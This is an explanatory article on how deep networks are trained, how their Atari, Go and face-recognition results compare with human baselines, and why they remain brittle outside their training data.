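# Deep networks that match or beat humans, and why learning has not removed their brittleness

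## What deep networks learn, and what "brittle" means

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples or rewards. Such networks recognise faces about as well as people do, and they beat people at the Atari game Breakout and the board game Go. Yet a trained network can lose most of its skill when its inputs stop resembling its training data, sometimes after a change that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call this weakness brittleness. Computer scientists were already using the word in the 1980s for programs made of hand-written rules, and some of them expected learning to fix the problem.

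### How training sets the weights

A network is made of simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone. Units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A deep network has many layers. In a face-recognition network, the inputs are the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and the outputs might be one score for each person on a list. In a Go network, the inputs encode the stones on the board and the outputs score the possible moves. Because all of this is arithmetic, a network produces an output for any input of the right size, and the face-recognition network would give each person on its list a score even for a photograph of a teapot.

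Training by example starts with random weights and a set of inputs labeled with the right answers. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Calculus gives a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

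A function with one weight can show how a training step works. Suppose the function output = w × side has to estimate the area of a square tile from the length of its side. The weight w starts at 1, and the training example is a tile with side 2 and area 4.

- The output is 1 × 2 = 2, and the loss, taken as the squared error, is (2 − 4)² = 4.
- The gradient is 2 × (output − answer) × side = 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. It is negative, so raising w will lower the loss.
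- With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 0.16.

A second step brings w to 1.96 and the loss to about 0.006, and further steps move w closer to 2. Training a real network adjusts millions or billions of weights at once in the same way. Backpropagation computes the gradients by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first.

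The trained function does well on tiles like the one it was trained on. For a side of 2.1 it gives 4.2, close to the true area of 4.41, but for a side of 10 it gives 20, when the true area is 100. Training could not have corrected that error, because the loss never included a tile of side 10. A deep network is far more flexible than a single multiplication and could fit the true curve, but its loss also measures error only on the examples it is given.

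In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error instead of from examples labeled with the right answer. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the program tries moves, at first more or less at random, and collects points. Training then adjusts the weights so that moves that led to more points become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Because the network learns by playing, its training data are the situations that its own play happened to reach.

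### Measuring skill, and three ways to lose it

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including how often each kind of input appears. Passport photographs taken in even light are one such source, and nightclub snapshots are another. To check that a network has done more than memorise, developers set some examples aside before training and test the network on them. This held-out test measures how well the network handles new inputs from the same source, but it gives no direct information about how well the network handles inputs from other sources.

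A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it now receives. Brittleness here means a large loss of performance after a change to the input or task that a competent person would handle easily. A network that cannot recognise a face in a blacked-out photograph is not brittle by this definition, because people cannot recognise the face either. "Human-level" and "superhuman" mean scoring as well as, or better than, a stated group of people on a stated test under stated conditions.

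Three kinds of change expose brittleness, and evidence that a network is brittle to one kind is not necessarily evidence that it is brittle to another. A face-recognition network can illustrate all three.

- **Altered inputs.** The task stays the same, but the photographs are darker or come from a different camera. What matters is how far accuracy falls, and how common such photographs are in use.
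- **A deliberate adversary.** The task stays the same, but somebody searches for a mistake, for instance by trying patterns on a pair of glasses until the network names the wrong person. A search of this kind can turn up failures that ordinary use would almost never produce. The result is an adversarial example or, in a game, an adversarial opponent.
- **A different task.** Somebody wants the network to translate a sentence. It has no inputs for words and no outputs for them, so it does not so much translate badly as not translate at all.

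### Brittle experts

Forty years ago, there were already programs that performed like experts yet made foolish mistakes. These expert systems were meant to hold a specialist's knowledge of one field, usually as a long list of if-then rules that programmers wrote after questioning specialists. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) granted that their performance was often very impressive but called them "brittle", by which he meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't indicate when they had reached their limits.

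His medical example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Physicians answered a series of questions about the patient, the symptoms and the laboratory results, and the program matched their answers against its rules and recommended a course of antibiotics. MYCIN reached human level in the sense defined above, under certain conditions. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had eight meningitis specialists compare its prescriptions with those of nine human prescribers on ten test cases, and the program earned an acceptability rating of 65%. That score is better than it looks, because specialists disagree among themselves. According to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, a later version of the same paper, their disagreement over the best treatment had already made an earlier trial hard to interpret,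 as had the risk of bias in judges who knew where the advice came from. McCarthy wrote that MYCIN scored above medical students, interns and practising physicians, and level with experts in bacterial disease, provided that the experts worked in the same way as the program.

McCarthy then described what MYCIN did when told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness or death, so the program had no way to represent whether the patient would survive the two weeks.

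Researchers came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was complete. Given its name, the program returned "unrecognized response", so users could see the gap in its knowledge. The cholera advice was worse because it looked like any other advice. McCarthy did not think it would necessarily kill anyone, since a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for how. MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. A deep network is closer to the cholera case, since it returns a score for the teapot too, unless somebody has built in a way to reject it.

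### Two proposed cures

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described brittleness as what happens when software meets problems that its builders did not foresee. They argued that people in that position fall back on more and more general knowledge, and when that runs out they reason by analogy from distant fields. A doctor at a loss, for example, may think of the disease as an enemy to contain. To give software the common sense it lacked, they planned to build a very large base of everyday facts and rules of thumb over the following decade. They had considered machine learning as an alternative but doubted it, because decades of work had convinced them that learning programs had difficulty scaling up without a substantial stock of real-world knowledge to start from. Their reason was that new knowledge is easiest to take in when it resembles something already known.

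John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan best known for inventing genetic algorithms, took the other side. His 1986 chapter "Escaping Brittleness" proposed general-purpose learning as the remedy for brittleness in rule-based systems. In *Induction*, published the same year, he and his co-authors promised performance and learning without the brittleness "characteristic of most expert systems in AI". Bull and Kovacs quote the passage in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*.

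Holland kept if-then rules but did not have people write them. In his learning classifier system, a rule's condition is a string of 0s, 1s and # signs, where # matches either digit, so the condition 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. The first rules are random. When an input arrives, every rule that matches it makes a bid, equal to a small constant times the rule's fitness (its record of earning reward) times its specificity (the share of its condition that is not #). If the constant is 0.1 and two rules each have a fitness of 30, then on the input 101 the exact rule 101 bids 0.1 × 30 × 1 = 3 and the looser rule 1#1 bids 0.1 × 30 × 2/3 = 2, so the exact rule has the advantage. On the input 111, only the looser rule matches, so it can still act.

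In this small example of the remedy for brittleness, precise rules handle familiar situations and general rules handle the rest. Rules grow stronger by gaining reward, and they pass part of it back to the rules that fired earlier and set up the success. A genetic algorithm copies strong rules, recombines them and occasionally changes a symbol to produce new candidates. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) recount that Holland expected this competition to let a system cope with "perpetual novelty" without losing what it had already learned, with new rules waiting "gracefully in the wings" until they were needed.

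Bull and Kovacs report that researchers found the full system complicated and had trouble getting it to behave as intended, and that interest waned until simpler versions revived it in the 1990s. They also describe a fault, exposed by later theory, in the way reward strengthened rules. An incorrect rule with a high average payoff could eliminate a correct one, so although programmers no longer had to foresee every case, learning had introduced a new way to end up with a wrong rule. Researchers called this fault overgeneralisation. It seems related to what people who study deep networks call a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

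Holland's hope that learning would overcome brittleness outlived his own system. Forrest and Mitchell credit his method with anticipating many ideas in modern reinforcement learning, and deep networks have since taken learning from data much further than he could in 1986. But they are an imperfect test of his proposal, because he thought adaptation had to be continual, and developers usually freeze a network's weights when training ends. A network that meets something new in use can then only apply what it has already learned. The entry *brittleness* in a glossary of AI terms accordingly lists two causes of sudden breakdown: the narrow domain of an expert system and the limited range of the training data in machine learning.

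Lohn (2020), of Georgetown University, also questions whether the old term "brittle" fits. He takes brittleness to mean that a system works well within some bounds and poorly outside them, and argues that neither part is certain for deep networks. He points out that even on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, well-known image classifiers and speech recognisers fail orders of magnitude more often than the systems engineers typically certify for critical uses. Testing whether learning cured brittleness therefore requires measuring both how well a network performs compared with people on inputs like its training data, and how much of that performance remains when the inputs change.

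## Playing against people: Breakout, other Atari games and Go

Games are convenient for comparing networks with people because they have built-in scoring and both sides can play by the same rules. But whether a program counts as superhuman depends on who the people were, how long they had practised and how long each game lasted.

### DQN: from pixels to the joystick

In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London AI company, trained a network to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. They called the method DQN, for deep Q-network. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, its major achievement was learning joystick actions from the raw pixels of the screen, without a hand-made description of the game. In 2015 the team published a version in *Nature* that it had tested on 49 games.

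The input is the last four frames of video, shrunk and turned to grey. A single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. The output is one number, called a Q-value, for each joystick action. The team told the network how many actions there were but not what they did. Each Q-value estimates how much reward the program will collect from now on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally moves at random to keep discovering new situations.

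To train the network, DQN compares each Q-value with a slightly better-informed estimate, made one step later:

target = reward just received + γ × (highest Q-value in the new situation)

The discount γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network gives "move right" a Q-value of 2. The program moves right, the ball breaks a brick worth 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has a Q-value of 3. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. The loss is the squared difference between 2 and 3.97, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the estimate. Early in training the targets are mostly guesswork, because they contain the network's own estimates. But they also contain the points actually scored, which over many updates improve the estimates, first for the moves just before a brick breaks and then for the moves that set them up.

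Training of this kind is unstable, and DQN needed two tricks to make it work. The first is experience replay, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The program stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them, so that long runs of nearly identical frames do not dominate. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off. The second trick is to compute the targets with an older copy of the network, so that they do not shift with every update.

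DQN used the same design and settings for all 49 games, but the team trained a separate network from scratch for each, so no single network learned to play them all. The network that plays Breakout, for example, was never trained on Pong.

### How the scores compare with a person's

DeepMind compared DQN with a professional games tester, who played on the same emulator without sound and could not pause or reload. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues note in *Human Learning in Atari* that the tester practised each game for two hours and that the human score is the average of about 20 plays after that. Each play lasted at most five minutes for both the tester and DQN.

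In Breakout the tester averaged 31.8 points and DQN 401.2, while a program pressing buttons at random got 1.7. Raw points mean little across games, since a good score is 15 in Pong and tens of thousands in some others, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score on which random play is 0% and the tester is 100%:

100 × (program − random) / (human − random)

For Breakout this gives 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 1,327%. Later lists of reference scores, such as the one in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), give the tester's score as 30.5, which would raise the result to 1,387%. Part of the lead came from a strategy DQN found by itself. It opened a tunnel at the side of the wall and sent the ball through, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and broke many of them without DQN having to hit it again.

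DQN did much worse in some other games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring anything. DQN reached 75% of the tester's score, the team's standard for human-level play, in 29 of the 49 games.

### Agent57 and the last few games

Five years later, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported the first program to score above the human baseline on all 57 games in the set that had become standard. Earlier programs had beaten that baseline on about 50 of them, often by enormous margins, but barely learned the rest. MuZero, another DeepMind program, scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture.

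The remaining games were hard for two reasons. In some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, hundreds of actions may pass before the first point, so a program that learns only from points has nothing to learn from. Agent57 adds a reward for novelty, which is large when the screen differs from what the program has seen before and shrinks as the situation becomes familiar. In Skiing, the score arrives only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the program has to connect a mistake with a penalty that comes much later. The discount factor γ sets how much weight such delayed rewards and penalties get. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its weight with γ = 0.99 and about 90% with γ = 0.9999.

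Because no single setting suits every game, Agent57 trains a family of 32 policies that differ in how much they discount future rewards and how much weight they give to novelty. A separate learning rule tracks which policies have been earning the most points and chooses them more often. Agent57 passed the human tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames of video, but needed 78 billion on Skiing. For each game, Badia and colleagues averaged six training runs and reported the highest score the average reached, which is a somewhat generous way to score a program.

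### Is the tester a fair standard?

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, had already objected that a person with two hours' practice plays far below the best humans. They proposed setting 100% at the human world record instead. The Breakout record is 864 points, the maximum available from the game's two walls of bricks. On this scale, DQN's score of 401.2 is about 46%, and the tester's 30.5 is about 3%.

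Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and a stronger variant of their own. On a scale where the tester scores 100%, the original Rainbow had a median score of about 200%, far below the median world record of 4,400%. Their variant had a median score of 3.1% when the world record was set to 100%, and it beat the record in 4 of 58 games.

Record holders often played for hours, while researchers usually stopped programs after 30 minutes, but removing this limit closed little of the gap. It raised the variant's median from 2.8% to 3.1% and the number of records it beat from one to four. The way researchers trained the programs seems to explain more. DQN and Rainbow cut every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work in every game. In Bowling, this makes a perfect game worth no more than a single pin, and the program learned to avoid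 strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Bank Heist, it found a bonus that reappeared and kept collecting it until time ran out.

The objection is right about most games, but not all. In Skiing the tester scored −4,336.9, compared with −17,098.1 for random play and −3,272 for the best possible run, so the tester was 92% of the way from random to perfect play. World records are also a flawed benchmark, because in games where a good player never dies, the score mostly measures how long somebody kept playing. Badia and colleagues accept that the tester's scores may understate human ability and say they represent "reasonable performance", which seems a fair description. A program that beats those scores plays better than a capable person who has recently learned the game.

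Later programs improved on both standards, though the averages can mislead. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calculated that Agent57 averaged 126% on the world-record scale, but found that programs had still not broken at least 35 of the 57 records. A few very high scores had pulled up the average. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, then broke 24 records with a program that learned to mix the behaviour of several policies. That program's average against the tester is above 10,000%, but its average on the world-record scale is 76.67% when each game can contribute at most double the record, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

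Training also became much less demanding. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), a program called MEME scored 83,683 in the game Alien after 1 billion frames, compared with 3,094 for Agent57 at the same stage. Agent57 eventually overtook it, scoring 252,890 after 90 billion frames. In *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), a program trained on a desktop PC for 200 million frames beat the listed human score on 52 of 60 games, compared with 22 for DQN. By the tester's standard, human-level play at Atari games no longer takes unusual resources.

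### AlphaGo

Nobody has to argue about weak baselines in Go, because the opponents were champions. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position allows around 250 moves, so a program can't look far ahead by trying everything, and for decades nobody had found a good formula for judging who was winning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. They built the program, AlphaGo, in stages:

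1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. On positions held out from training, it picked the human's move 57% of the time.
2. A copy of that network played games against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from the games it won more likely.
3. A value network learned to predict the winner from a position. The team took each training position from a different self-play game. When it had used many positions from the same game, the network memorised who won that game and did poorly on new ones.
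4. During a match, a tree search combined the two networks. It explored possible continuations one at a time, many thousands of times per move.

Each exploration starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. AlphaGo judges that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, and then updates the average for every move along the path. To choose which move to follow, it adds a bonus to each move's average:

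bonus = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and there have been 100 visits so far. Move A has an average of 0.52, a P of 0.4 and 79 visits, so its total is 0.52 + 0.4 × 10/80 = 0.57. Move B has an average of 0.50, a P of 0.2 and 19 visits, so its total is 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/20 = 0.60. The search tries B next, even though A has the higher average, because it has visited B much less. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

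AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, the first time a program had defeated a professional on the full-sized board. It did less well in five informal games with less thinking time, winning three and losing two. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles, in a five-game match in Seoul with two hours per player. AlphaGo won four games to one. It lost the fourth game after Lee found an unexpected move in the middle of the board and AlphaGo followed it with a series of poor ones.

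The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the project, recalls that players learn to use this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some spectators thought AlphaGo's human operator had misplaced the stone, but it later helped to win the game. The policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo therefore did more than copy the games it had trained on, because its search and value network could favour a move to which its model of human play gave a very low probability.

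### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, used no human games. Silver's team gave it the rules and a single network with random weights. For each position, the network output move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. The program played itself, using tree search to choose each move. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimate closer to the game's result. The search almost always played better than the network alone, so it gave the network a stronger player to imitate, and as the network improved, so did the search.

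After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days. Silver says in the same interview that it rediscovered the joseki, the corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, and then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals now study and play these new sequences. Human games had evidently given AlphaGo a useful start, but a program could learn to play better than any person without them.

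AlphaZero (2018) applied nearly the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. As with DQN, DeepMind used one general method but trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero's opponents in these tests were programs already far stronger than people. Concluding that it is superhuman therefore assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one.

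### How much practice each side had

The programs practised far more than the people they played. Atari video runs at 60 frames a second, so 200 million frames amount to about 38 days of nonstop play. Fan calculates that the 100 billion frames used to train the most demanding programs amount to 52.7 years of play, longer than Atari games had existed when Fan was writing.

| Player | Game | Practice |
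|---|---|---|
| Novices studied by Tsividis and colleagues | One Atari game | 15 minutes |
| DeepMind's tester | Each Atari game | About 2 hours |
| DQN | Each Atari game | About 38 days |
| Agent57, to pass the tester | Skiing | About 41 years |
| A person playing five games a day for 30 years | Go | About 55,000 games |
| AlphaGo Zero, longer run | Go | 29 million games |

Novices recruited online each played one of four games they had never tried, knowing only which keys to use. In three of the games, some reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. An improved version of DQN had needed up to 920 hours, and in two of the games it never caught up with the novices. The comparison favors people a little, since Tsividis and colleagues plotted each person's best score so far against the tester's average, and they had picked those two games because people were known to do better at them. They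 also point out that people start with a working visual system, while a network has to learn to see from scratch.

To find out what else people bring to a game, Tsividis and colleagues changed the conditions in Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo on drifting ice. In one version they blurred the birds and fish so that players could not recognize them. This made no clear difference, with first games averaging 417 points, against 356 with the normal picture. Reading the instruction manual raised the average to 1,848. The manual explained the rules but did not show anybody playing, so the researchers take the higher scores as a sign that people quickly build a model of how the game works and use it to plan.

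Long practice makes a high score harder to interpret. A program that plays well after 38 days of practice may have trained on something close to nearly every situation in the test, while a person who plays well after 15 minutes must be handling many situations for the first time. Long practice does not make a network brittle, though, and in Go it led to discoveries that people had missed.

### Playing under fixed rules

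Atari tests do little to separate those two explanations, because researchers usually train and test a program on the same game. The emulator adds no randomness, so a program could get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses. One remedy is to make the emulator repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time, instead of the one the program chooses. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with this change, made all 18 joystick actions available, and stopped signalling lost lives during training. Its median on the world-record scale fell from 4.2% to 2.6%.

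Even with these changes, the walls, the enemies and the scoring stay the same. DQN's result in Breakout is good evidence of skill at Breakout as Atari made it, and AlphaGo's victories are very strong evidence of skill at 19 × 19 Go against people who play roughly as strong players do. Neither result shows how the program would do with a different paddle or a smaller board, or against an opponent who plays in a way that no strong player would. Programs have done much worse in separate experiments of this kind. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found large drops in performance even on simplified Atari games, and amateurs have beaten superhuman Go programs with strategies that would fail against a competent person.

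## Comparing networks with people at recognising faces and objects

The rules of a game determine who wins, but to compare a network with people at recognising faces or objects, researchers have to choose photographs, label them and find people to take the same test. Each of these choices can change whether the network scores above or below human level.

### DeepFace

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2014, Taigman, Yang and colleagues at Facebook and Tel Aviv University came close to human accuracy on the standard test of this skill. *DeepFace* describes their network, which they trained to identify which of 4,030 people appeared in each of 4.4 million Facebook photographs. For the test, they used the network to turn each face into a list of numbers and then compared the lists, which also works for people who were not in the training data.

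The test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, consists of 6,000 pairs of celebrity photographs from the web. DeepFace judged 97.35% of the pairs correctly, and people who saw only the cropped faces judged 97.53% correctly. DeepFace therefore made about 159 mistakes and people made about 148. The standard error of DeepFace's score was 0.25 percentage points, or 15 pairs, so the test could not really show which was more accurate.

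The human figure comes from Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), who also ran the test with uncropped photographs. When people could see hair, clothes and background, they scored 99.20%, or about 48 mistakes. That is closer to how people recognise each other in ordinary life, but the cropped figure is the fairer comparison for a system that is given little except the face. Both figures may slightly overstate people's ability, because some participants will have known the celebrities.

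DeepFace's best score also depended on extra steps. A single network, with no training on photographs from the test collection, scored 95.92%. Fitting a small classifier to labelled pairs from the collection raised this to 97.00%, and combining several networks brought it to 97.35%.

Alignment was a more important aid. Before the network saw a face, other software located points such as the corners of the eyes, fitted a three-dimensional model to them, and redrew the face as if it were looking straight at the camera. With faces aligned only in two dimensions, accuracy was 94.3%, and with no alignment it was 87.9%. The error rate without alignment was about four times that of the single network with full alignment. A much simpler classifier reached 91.4% on fully aligned faces, which was better than the network did without alignment.

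Alignment mattered so much because several of the network's layers learned separate weights for each region of the picture, on the assumption that the eyes and mouth would always be in the same place. The lower scores mean that much of DeepFace's near-human accuracy depended on a step its designers had built by hand. They are not quite evidence of brittleness, since the team trained a separate network for two-dimensional alignment, and with no alignment parts of the face could fall outside the crop.

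Taigman and colleagues warned that training on one source of photographs and testing on another hurts performance considerably. About 75% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild are men, and professional photographers took most of the pictures, so a system tuned to that collection may do worse elsewhere. A single DeepFace network scored 97.00% on these celebrity photographs but 91.4% on pairs of YouTube clips, where faces were often blurred or far away. The best earlier method scored 79.7% on the clips.

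### Face specialists against four networks

DeepFace's human baseline did not come from people who compare faces for a living. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested several groups of specialists on the same photographs as four networks built between 2015 and 2017. Phillips works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also runs the main public tests of commercial face recognition. The people were:

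- 57 forensic facial examiners, whose detailed comparisons can serve as evidence in court;
- 30 facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons to generate leads;
- 13 super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural ability to recognise faces;
- 53 fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but no special expertise in faces;
- 31 undergraduate students, standing in for the general public.

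Everyone judged the same 20 pairs of photographs, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The students took the test in one sitting, while the others had three months. The face professionals could also use their laboratories' own tools and methods. Each network gave every pair a similarity score.

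The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *A Covariate-Adjusted Homogeneity Test with Application to Facial Recognition Accuracy Assessment* (Nguyen, Phillips and Tang, 2023) describes this curve as a plot of correct acceptances of same-person pairs against false acceptances of different-person pairs as the threshold for saying "same" changes. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with a tie counting as half.

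If someone rates two same-person pairs +3 and +1, and two different-person pairs +2 and −2, comparing each same-person pair with each different-person pair gives four comparisons. A comparison is correct when the same-person pair has the higher rating. The +3 is higher than both +2 and −2, and the +1 is higher than −2 but lower than +2. Three of the four comparisons are correct, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

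The median AUC was 0.93 for examiners, 0.87 for reviewers, 0.83 for super-recognisers, 0.76 for fingerprint examiners and 0.68 for students. The 2015 network scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the 2016 network scored 0.76. The two networks from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96, the second slightly above the median for examiners.

The best network was only slightly more accurate than the median examiner. Twelve same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs allow 96 comparisons between one of each, of which the median examiner got about 89 right and the best network about 92. Accuracy also varied widely between individuals. About 35% of the examiners beat the best network, and every group except the students included somebody who made no errors. Each of the three specialist groups also had at least one member who did worse than the median student.

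The choice of photographs may have favoured the networks. Phillips and colleagues wanted hard pairs, so they looked for ones that had defeated algorithms from 2006 or fooled students, then ranked them by how difficult examiners had found them in an earlier test with a 30-second limit. The pairs were therefore chosen partly because people had found them hard, but they were not screened against the four new networks. All the faces were roughly frontal, and the researchers called for further tests with other viewpoints, poor-quality images and more varied groups of people.

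Combining a person with a network worked better than either alone. The researchers rescaled the network's scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged the two for each pair of faces. If an examiner rates the faces of two different people +1 and the network gives them −2, the average is −0.5, which is closer to the correct end of the scale than the examiner's rating. One examiner combined with the best network had a median AUC of 1.0, significantly better than two examiners combined. Adding the second-best network did not improve the result further, and combining an examiner with the 2015 network did not help.

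Averaging reduces errors most when the judges make different ones, so these results suggest that the best network and the examiners tended to misjudge different pairs. The combination can still make errors, despite its median of 1.0 on 20 pairs. Four examiners together also reached a median of 1.0, as did three super-recognisers, while ten students reached only 0.88.

### The same accuracy by different routes

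Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, looked more closely at how the experts differed. They used a test that European forensic institutes run every year to check their practitioners. It again had 20 difficult pairs, 13 of the same person and 7 of different people. Sixteen examiners worked alone, and 19 forensic laboratories submitted joint answers from teams of two to seven. Thirty-seven super-recognisers and 106 novices, most of them London police officers, also took the test, along with ten openly available networks.

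Accuracy here is the same AUC measure, expressed as a percentage. The two tests used different pairs, so the scores below can be compared within a column but not across columns.

| Group | Phillips and colleagues, median AUC | Towler and colleagues, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories (teams) | not tested | 97.4% |
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 | 91.0% |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 88.0% |
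| Networks | 0.68 to 0.96 (four networks) | 87.6% (ten networks) |
| Students or novices | 0.68 | 76.2% |

The differences between individual examiners, super-recognisers and networks in the 2023 test were small enough to be due to chance. All three did clearly better than novices, and the laboratories did clearly better than all the others. Towler and colleagues did not know how the laboratory teams had reached their decisions, but when they combined scores themselves, they again found that mixing different kinds of expert raised accuracy.

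Examiners and super-recognisers had similar scores but worked quite differently. Examiners reported taking 8.7 hours on average over the 20 pairs, and super-recognisers 1.1 hours. In a separate test with only two seconds to look at each pair, super-recognisers still did well, but examiners did no better than students. Examiners seem to rely on comparing faces slowly, feature by feature.

Super-recognisers and forensic examiners also made different mistakes. Many of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident statements that two different people were the same, an error the examiners never made. Nearly 10% of the examiners' answers were "inconclusive", compared with 0.27% of the super-recognisers' answers. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found much the same pattern, with examiners using the whole rating scale and super-recognisers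 clustering at its confident end. AUC doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the order of the ratings, so two people with the same AUC could differ greatly as witnesses in court.

The networks differed from both groups of people in which faces they treated as similar. This matters for brittleness because a network may fail on different photographs than a person would, even if the two were equally accurate on 20 pairs. An employer who knows that an examiner is good at comparing faces also has a rough idea of which photographs will give the examiner trouble, but that idea may not hold for a network.

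People's test results do not transfer perfectly between settings either. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) studied 270 Berlin police officers, 68 of whom qualified as super-recognisers on laboratory tests. As a group, the super-recognisers did better than their colleagues on real police material, but the laboratory tests were not very good at predicting which individual officers would excel. Ramon and Vowels also object that the 2018 study counted people as super-recognisers if they had scored above average on any one of the published tests. In their view, nobody yet knows how super-recognisers compare with face recognition technology.

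### Commercial systems in 2026

NIST's tests are far larger than any contest with people. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs that it keeps private. In verification, the algorithm gives two photographs a similarity score, and the system's owner sets the threshold that the score must reach to count as a match. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, defines the two possible errors. The false match rate is the proportion of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate is the proportion of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so both are needed to describe accuracy.

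NIST gives these rates as fractions, not percentages. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the algorithm ranked 112th for comparing border-crossing photographs in NIST's March 2026 results had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of 0.000001. This means it wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a setting where it would accept one impostor in a million.

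No people took that test. For a rough comparison, Towler and colleagues report that the average person gets 20% to 30% of answers wrong when matching unfamiliar faces, and that passport officers did about as badly in some studies. Those experiments used other photographs, and people answering "same" or "different" don't keep to a limit of one false match in a million. But the gap is wide enough that leading systems are very probably more accurate than untrained people on ordinary identity photographs.

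Grother illustrates the recent progress with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Grother also put a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people and had ten algorithms search for it using other pictures of him. They ranked the right portrait first, with a high score, even from a picture with his head turned by 90 degrees. Most or all of the algorithms failed on a few pictures. Few people could attempt this task, but the test used only one man's photographs, so it doesn't measure how accurate the algorithms are in general.

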